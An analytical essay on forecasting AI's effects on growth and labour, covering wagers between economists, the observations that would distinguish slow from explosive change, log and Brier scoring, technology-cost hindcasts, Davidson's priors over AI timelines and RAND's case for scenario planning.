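Other forecasters have taken sides in Moll's bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% through 2033. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is on William MacAskill's side, and Robin Hanson is on Moll's. Moll could lose $80,000 or win $20,000, according to the economist Arnold Kling, as reported by EconoTimes.

Hanson and Moll could both win the bet in 2033 without learning which of them understands the economics better. Hanson expects human-level AI to bring growth far above 15%, but thinks it is more than a century away. Moll doubts that growth would be that fast even with very capable AI. If growth did reach 15%, however, it would be very strong evidence against Moll's view.

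The stakes also matter less to believers in extreme growth than they seem to. Someone who expects to be hundreds of times richer has little use for an extra $80,000, just as they have little reason to buy a 30-year bond. This problem is smaller if growth has only just reached 15%, but it would make a similar bet on the economy of 2050 hard to interpret.

Brynjolfsson has a more modest bet with Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who has long argued that modern inventions do less for growth than electricity and the car engine did. Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. At 1.8% a year, output per hour rises 19.5% in ten years, compared with 14.9% at the 1.4% average he cites for the previous decade.

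This bet will settle a disagreement about the 2020s, but it won't show whether AI is about to overtake labour. Brynjolfsson would win with a result of 2%, which would still fit most of the cautious forecasts. The bet also doesn't specify a cause, so he could win because of the productivity gains that Carollo and colleagues trace to the years before generative AI.

### Which observations would separate the theories

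*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes what different rates of AI progress would do to the US economy by 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and 0.1 points to unemployment. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%.

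A fall of 15 points in four years would be about 15 times as fast as the decline in the American business labour share since 2010, even if that decline was the full four points. The old trend could not explain such a fall, but another fall of one or two points by 2030 would be consistent with almost every theory.

| Observation | Slow change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending stays high for two more years | Possible | Expected |
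| Productivity grows 2–3% a year | Expected if AI helps somewhat | Possible in the early years |
| Employment falls only among young workers in exposed jobs | Possible | Possible in the early years |
| Productivity grows 5% or more for several years | Very unlikely | Expected |
| The labour share falls by two or more points a year | Very unlikely | Expected |
| Employment falls sharply at all ages in exposed jobs, mostly at firms that use AI | Unlikely | Expected |

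Gad Levanon, another forecaster quoted by EconoTimes, expects US growth to average 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. That would be well above most current forecasts, but it would not settle whether AI will cause explosive growth. Even Moll and Imas expect very capable AI to produce slightly faster growth than that, and an explosion could also begin with a few years of growth in that range.

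Several of these observations are more informative together. High investment with flat productivity could mean that firms are still reorganising or that they have wasted their money. If AI companies' revenue also stopped growing, waste would be the more likely explanation. If productivity rose mainly in the industries that use AI most, and the labour share fell there too, an unrelated trend would be an unlikely cause.

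These tests are much better for ruling out a wrong forecast of rapid change than for confirming a forecast of slow change. If an economist predicts 15% growth by 2030 and it stays at 2%, the prediction has failed. But growth can stay ordinary for decades before machines take over the last human task, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's first simulation. Someone who expects explosive growth only after that point would predict ordinary statistics until then. To make their forecast testable earlier, they would need to name the tasks that still require people and say when machines should be able to do each one at a lower cost.

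## How should uncertainty be expressed and updated?

Many forecasts about AI and labour will not resolve for decades, but people have to compare them, revise them and act on them before then. This is much easier when forecasters give a full probability distribution instead of a single year.

### The chance of "never"

The distribution should include some probability that the event never happens. Quoting a median conditional on the event happening, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 for AGI, can hide that probability.

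Conditional medians can rank forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose Ana gives a 60% chance that AI will ever outweigh human labour, with a median date of 2045 if it does. Carl gives a 95% chance, with a median of 2050. Ana's date is earlier, but she gives only a 30% chance by 2045, while Carl gives 47.5% by 2050. To match Carl's chance by 2050, Ana would have to place more than half of her remaining 30 percentage points between 2045 and 2050. If she gave less than a 50% chance that it would ever happen, she would have no overall median.

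A forecaster's dates should also move later as time passes without the event. Suppose someone gives an event a 40% chance of happening within 25 years, a 40% chance of happening later and a 20% chance of never happening. If 25 years pass without it, the two remaining probabilities rise in proportion, to 67% for later and 33% for never. The expected date moves later even though the forecaster's reasoning hasn't changed, so a receding date isn't always a sign of bad forecasting. But a forecaster who only said "within a decade" can't show that the original forecast allowed for a delay.

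### Scoring a forecast while we wait

If an event hasn't happened yet, we can still compare forecasters by the probability each gave to it not happening by now. Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance of explosive growth beginning in any year, and another gives 10%. The probability of ten years without it is 0.98^10, or 82%, according to the first forecaster, and 0.9^10, or 35%, according to the second. Ten such years would therefore favour the first forecaster by 2.3 to 1. Someone who initially found the two equally believable should then give the first a 70% chance of being right.

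| What happens | Probability at 2% a year | Probability at 10% a year | Which forecast it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for 10 years | 82% | 35% | 2%, by 2.3 to 1 |
| Nothing for 27 years | 58% | 5.8% | 2%, by 10 to 1 |
| Event in year 1 | 2% | 10% | 10%, by 5 to 1 |
| Event in year 11 | 1.6% | 3.5% | 10%, by 2.1 to 1 |
| Event in year 20 | 1.4% | 1.4% | Neither |

Ten years without the event is weak evidence, and if the event happened in the eleventh year, the evidence overall would favour the opposite conclusion. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes 27 years without the event.

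The logarithmic score quantifies this comparison. Each forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. After ten years without the event, the 2% forecaster scores ln(0.82) = −0.20 and the 10% forecaster scores ln(0.35) = −1.05. The difference of 0.85 is the logarithm of 2.3, the ratio of the two probabilities, so it measures the strength of the evidence. The yearly scores add up to the score for the whole period. The Brier score lacks these properties. On the single question of whether explosive growth would begin within ten years, the two forecasters' Brier scores are 0.03 and 0.42, which makes the first look about 13 times better than the second.

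Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, and a rule awards them the probability they gave to whatever actually happens. They would expect to score 0.58 by stating 70% but 0.70 by claiming 100%, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, stating 70% gives an average of −0.61, and claiming 90% lowers it to −0.76. Open Philanthropy found that some long-range forecasting studies that planned to check their results did not use a proper rule.

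The two scores differ most for unlikely events. If one economist gives explosive growth a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and nearly 1). Their logarithmic scores are further apart (−4.6 and −6.9) because the first economist thought it ten times as likely as the second did. A forecaster who gave it zero would get an infinitely bad score, which is harsh, but giving an event no chance amounts to claiming that no evidence could change your mind.

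Waiting to see what happens tests only the part of a forecast that covers the years already passed. Cotra's 2020 model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, that outcome will have been about 1.8 times as likely under Cotra's model as under a forecast that gave it a 50% chance. A forecaster who expects nothing before 2040 loses no points until then if nothing arrives, even if the forecast for the 2040s is badly wrong.

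### Testing a method on the past

In a hindcast, researchers give a forecasting method only the data available at a past date and compare its forecast with what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + trend + random shock

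The shocks are permanent. If a shortage pushes up the price of solar panels, the model expects the price to start falling again from its new level, with no return to the old trend line. A forecast for *h* years ahead simply adds *h* years of trend to today's log cost. It goes wrong partly because shocks build up and partly because the forecaster has only estimated the trend, so the same yearly error repeats *h* times. If the estimate uses *m* yearly changes, the squared error grows in proportion to

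h + h²/m

The table shows the typical size of the error as a multiple of one year's shock.

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

Farmer and Lafond went through each technology's history year by year, estimated the trend from the latest five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. The model fitted well once they allowed for runs of good or bad years. They chose the strength of this effect to match the errors, so that part of the model still lacks an independent test.

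Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year. The model's central forecast for 2030 works out to about $0.15, with a two-standard-deviation range from about $0.02 to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The range is wide, but its width is based on the model's past errors, and few AI timelines have a similar basis for their ranges.

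The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole history, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. Farmer and Lafond report that adding or removing data made little difference to their basic results, but their findings are still about technologies that kept improving.

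### Experts against simple models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked expert and model forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The experts had given ranges of likely costs, while four simple models extended past trends, based either on time or on how much of the technology people had installed. CMCC, one of the institutes involved, reports in its announcement *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely than the experts' ranges to contain the actual cost. The models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies.

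The experts' main problem was overconfidence. Their ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the models'. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same fault in many earlier studies. One remedy is to ask experts about things they can judge better than future costs. In the method described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, and analysts then look up how quickly costs have fallen for similar technologies. For AI, the equivalent would be to ask researchers which tasks systems still fail at, and why, before asking anyone to forecast a year.

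However, both the experts and the models expected too little progress in five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was new policies and market forces that reshaped the whole energy sector. Those forces affected all six technologies, so the five underestimates are closer to one independent error than to five. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Because the errors run in both directions, forecasters can't correct for them by moving every date earlier or later.

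### When the regime changes

A hindcast tests a method only against the kinds of change that happened in the past. Some of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied went through breaks in their trends, so the error ranges allow for breaks of ordinary size and frequency. But none of the 53 technologies took over most of the research needed to improve it, and none could replace workers across the whole economy. If AI does either, its past trend may stop being a guide, and a hindcast on those technologies could not have revealed that.

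Space launch is a recent example of a break. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of launch costs, finds that costs began to fall faster with experience from about 2010. Its central forecast therefore uses the growth in launches since then, and predicts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. A forecaster in 2009 who tested methods on the previous fifty years would have had no reason to choose this method.

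A method can also perform extremely well until it fails. The rule that US output per person grows about 2% a year would have done well in hindcasts for most of the past century, and it will keep doing so until a large acceleration begins, if one ever does. So a good hindcast is a reason to trust a method while the process behind the data stays the same. Forecasters have to use theory and other evidence to judge whether it will.

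Expectations can also keep a trend going. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the review published by RAND, points out that Moore's law started as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. AI companies that plan their data centres around a forecast may help make it come true, but they could also abandon the trend together if investors lost confidence.

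### Davidson's starting point

Before looking at detailed evidence about AI, a forecaster can ask how often ambitious research projects succeed. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) uses this approach to set a starting probability for AGI, which he defines as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person and at no greater cost. He treats each year of research as a trial that may succeed or fail, beginning in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI.

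Each failure makes success in the next trial look a little less likely. In the simplest version of the rule, the chance of success next year is

1/(a + n)

where *n* is the number of failed years so far and 1/*a* was the chance of success in the first year. Setting *a* to 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, the standard choice for someone who knows nothing. But it implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson's prior is "semi-informative" because he sets the first-year chance with some general knowledge about how hard such projects are.

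| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2027, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 72 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |

Seventy years of failure greatly reduce the 1-in-2 chance but barely affect the 1-in-300 chance, so anyone who thought the problem was hard from the start has little reason to give up because of them. Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years or computing power as trials. Both have grown fast, so a recent year contains many more trials than 1960 did, which raises the chance of success soon. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible inputs giving 1% to 18%. For 2100, *Report on semi-informative priors* gives a central estimate of 20% and a range of 5% to 35%.

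Everyone who forecasts AGI starts from some view of how often such efforts succeed. Davidson's method at least puts numbers on that view so that others can dispute it, although the trials it counts are artificial. In a discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, one reader called it useless because AI research has no clear first trial and the supposed first trial tells us nothing about later ones.

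His estimate leaves out nearly everything specific to AI, so forecasters should expect to move away from it. By Bayes' rule, if some evidence is five times as likely when AGI is due by 2036 as when it isn't, the 8% rises to 30%. Reaching 50% takes evidence 11.5 times as likely. Someone who now gives even odds for 2036 can ask whether recent progress is that much more likely if AGI is near. Rapid progress in programming, for example, might also be quite likely if AI stalls on everything else.

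### Combining models that disagree

Suppose one method gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2036 and Davidson's gives 8%. A forecaster who trusts them equally can average the probabilities and get 29%. Averaging the dates is much worse, because the result may be unlikely under both models. If one model's median is 2032 and another's is 2080, for example, the average is 2056. Averaging the probabilities for each year still gives weight to both early and late dates.

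The weights should change as evidence comes in. Equal weights on the 2% and 10% forecasters give a 6% chance of the event in the first year. After ten years without it, the weights become 70% and 30%, and the combined chance for the next year falls to 4.4%, even though neither forecaster has changed their yearly estimate.

Adding models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both were too high or both were too low, and by similar amounts. Someone who saw the two agree might have become more confident without good reason. AI forecasts based on computing power, benchmark scores and company revenue may also share errors, because these measures tend to rise together.

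Sensitivity analysis tests how much the answer changes when the inputs change. Its main use is to show which input deserves more research. Testing one input at a time can miss interactions between them. In Biological Anchors, for example, changing the rate of algorithmic progress had little effect until the cap on that progress was also removed. It helps to vary the model's structure as well as its numbers. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that defensible models could give very different cost projections even with the same learning rate. The models differed in their assumptions, such as whether experience in one region lowers costs in another.

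### Learning sooner

Conditional forecasts separate claims that a single date combines. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that AI can do month-long office projects by 2030 and, if it can, a 20% chance that economic growth exceeds 10% by 2040. Different experts can then work on each part. Karger and colleagues used such forecasts to find that the economists they surveyed disagreed mostly about economics. But we can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. The economists thought the scenario of rapid AI progress unlikely, so if they are right, we will probably never score their forecasts for it.

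RAND's review recommends conditional questions because officials can't tell from a probability alone whether their choices would change it. It suggests asking how timelines would differ under different investment or diplomatic policies. However, if governments restrict AI only when progress is already alarming, forecasters may correctly expect faster growth with restrictions than without them. Their forecasts would then make restrictions look good for growth, even if they slow it. To learn a policy's effect, officials have to ask what would happen if the government adopted it for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

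Another way to learn sooner is to choose near-term questions whose answers would change the long-range forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will outweigh human labour by 2050 and is considering these questions:

| Question about 2028 | Chance of yes | 2050 forecast if yes | 2050 forecast if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI agents run whole accounting departments at ordinary firms? | 20% | 62% | 22% |
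| Does the best score on a popular AI test pass 90%? | 50% | 31% | 29% |

The accounting question is far more useful, even though the forecaster is more certain of the answer. The table can also be used to check consistency, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to today's 30%. Anyone who would raise their forecast after good news but leave it unchanged after bad news is making a mistake. Writing down both numbers in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

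RAND's review recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. It also describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Short-range questions can therefore show who is learning from their mistakes, but they can't establish that the same people are right about 2050. In the 2022 tournament, there was almost no link between forecasters' accuracy and their long-range views. According to Open Philanthropy, most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the source of much of what we know about superforecasters, covered only one to six months. The forecaster's 62% and 22% are also judgements that nobody can score before 2050.

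Reciprocal scoring lets organisers reward forecasters immediately on questions that can't resolve soon. Organisers split accurate forecasters into two groups, ask each person to predict the other group's median answer, and give a prize to those who come closest. If participants expect the other group to reason carefully about the question, their best strategy is usually to do the same. Organisers can test the method by using it on questions that resolve within a year and comparing the results with those from ordinary scoring.

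Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement even when everyone is wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A participant who predicted that number exactly would have won a reciprocal prize, while one who correctly thought the chance was much higher would have lost unless they hid their view. Reciprocal scoring is better at making people think hard about shared evidence than at finding new evidence. This matters a great deal for AI, because the most valuable forecaster may be someone who knows something the others don't.

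### RAND's case for planning by scenario

RAND's review rates the signals that officials might use to judge AI timelines. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it has been. The review gives "high" ratings to investment, trends in computing power and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. It gives "medium" to the continued improvement of models with scale. Specific dates get "low" because they have no track record and depend heavily on uncertain inputs. Forecasts of economic impact also get "low" because experts from different fields disagree about them. Large language models wrote most of the review's text under the direction of RAND's researchers, who checked and revised it.

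The "high" rating for earlier dates seems generous. Surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved earlier, but the people behind them follow the same news and often read each other's work. The review itself warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to the same errors.

RAND's review concludes that officials should stop debating exact probabilities and prepare for several plausible, serious and hard-to-handle futures, as military planners do for a war over Taiwan. It favours measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. This advice doesn't depend on a model's forecast for 2036 being correct, and it guards against planning only for the most comfortable future.

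But planners can't prepare for everything, and calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough statement of probability. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of losses if AI displaced workers very quickly. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of such rapid displacement is above 5%. A forecaster who says 15% and one who says 50% should both support it, without needing to settle their disagreement. If the programme cost $8 billion, the break-even probability would be 40%, and only the second forecaster should support it. RAND's approach works well for the cheap programme, but deciding on an expensive one requires probabilities, even poor ones. Without them, the possibility of a catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending, a problem acknowledged in the review.

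For jobs, the review suggests that governments set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance now, and expand them when they observe people losing work. This makes the policy less dependent on predicting when job losses will happen. It works if displacement takes years, but the review acknowledges that a sudden loss of office jobs could overwhelm such programmes. How much more governments should spend preparing for a sudden loss depends on how likely it is.
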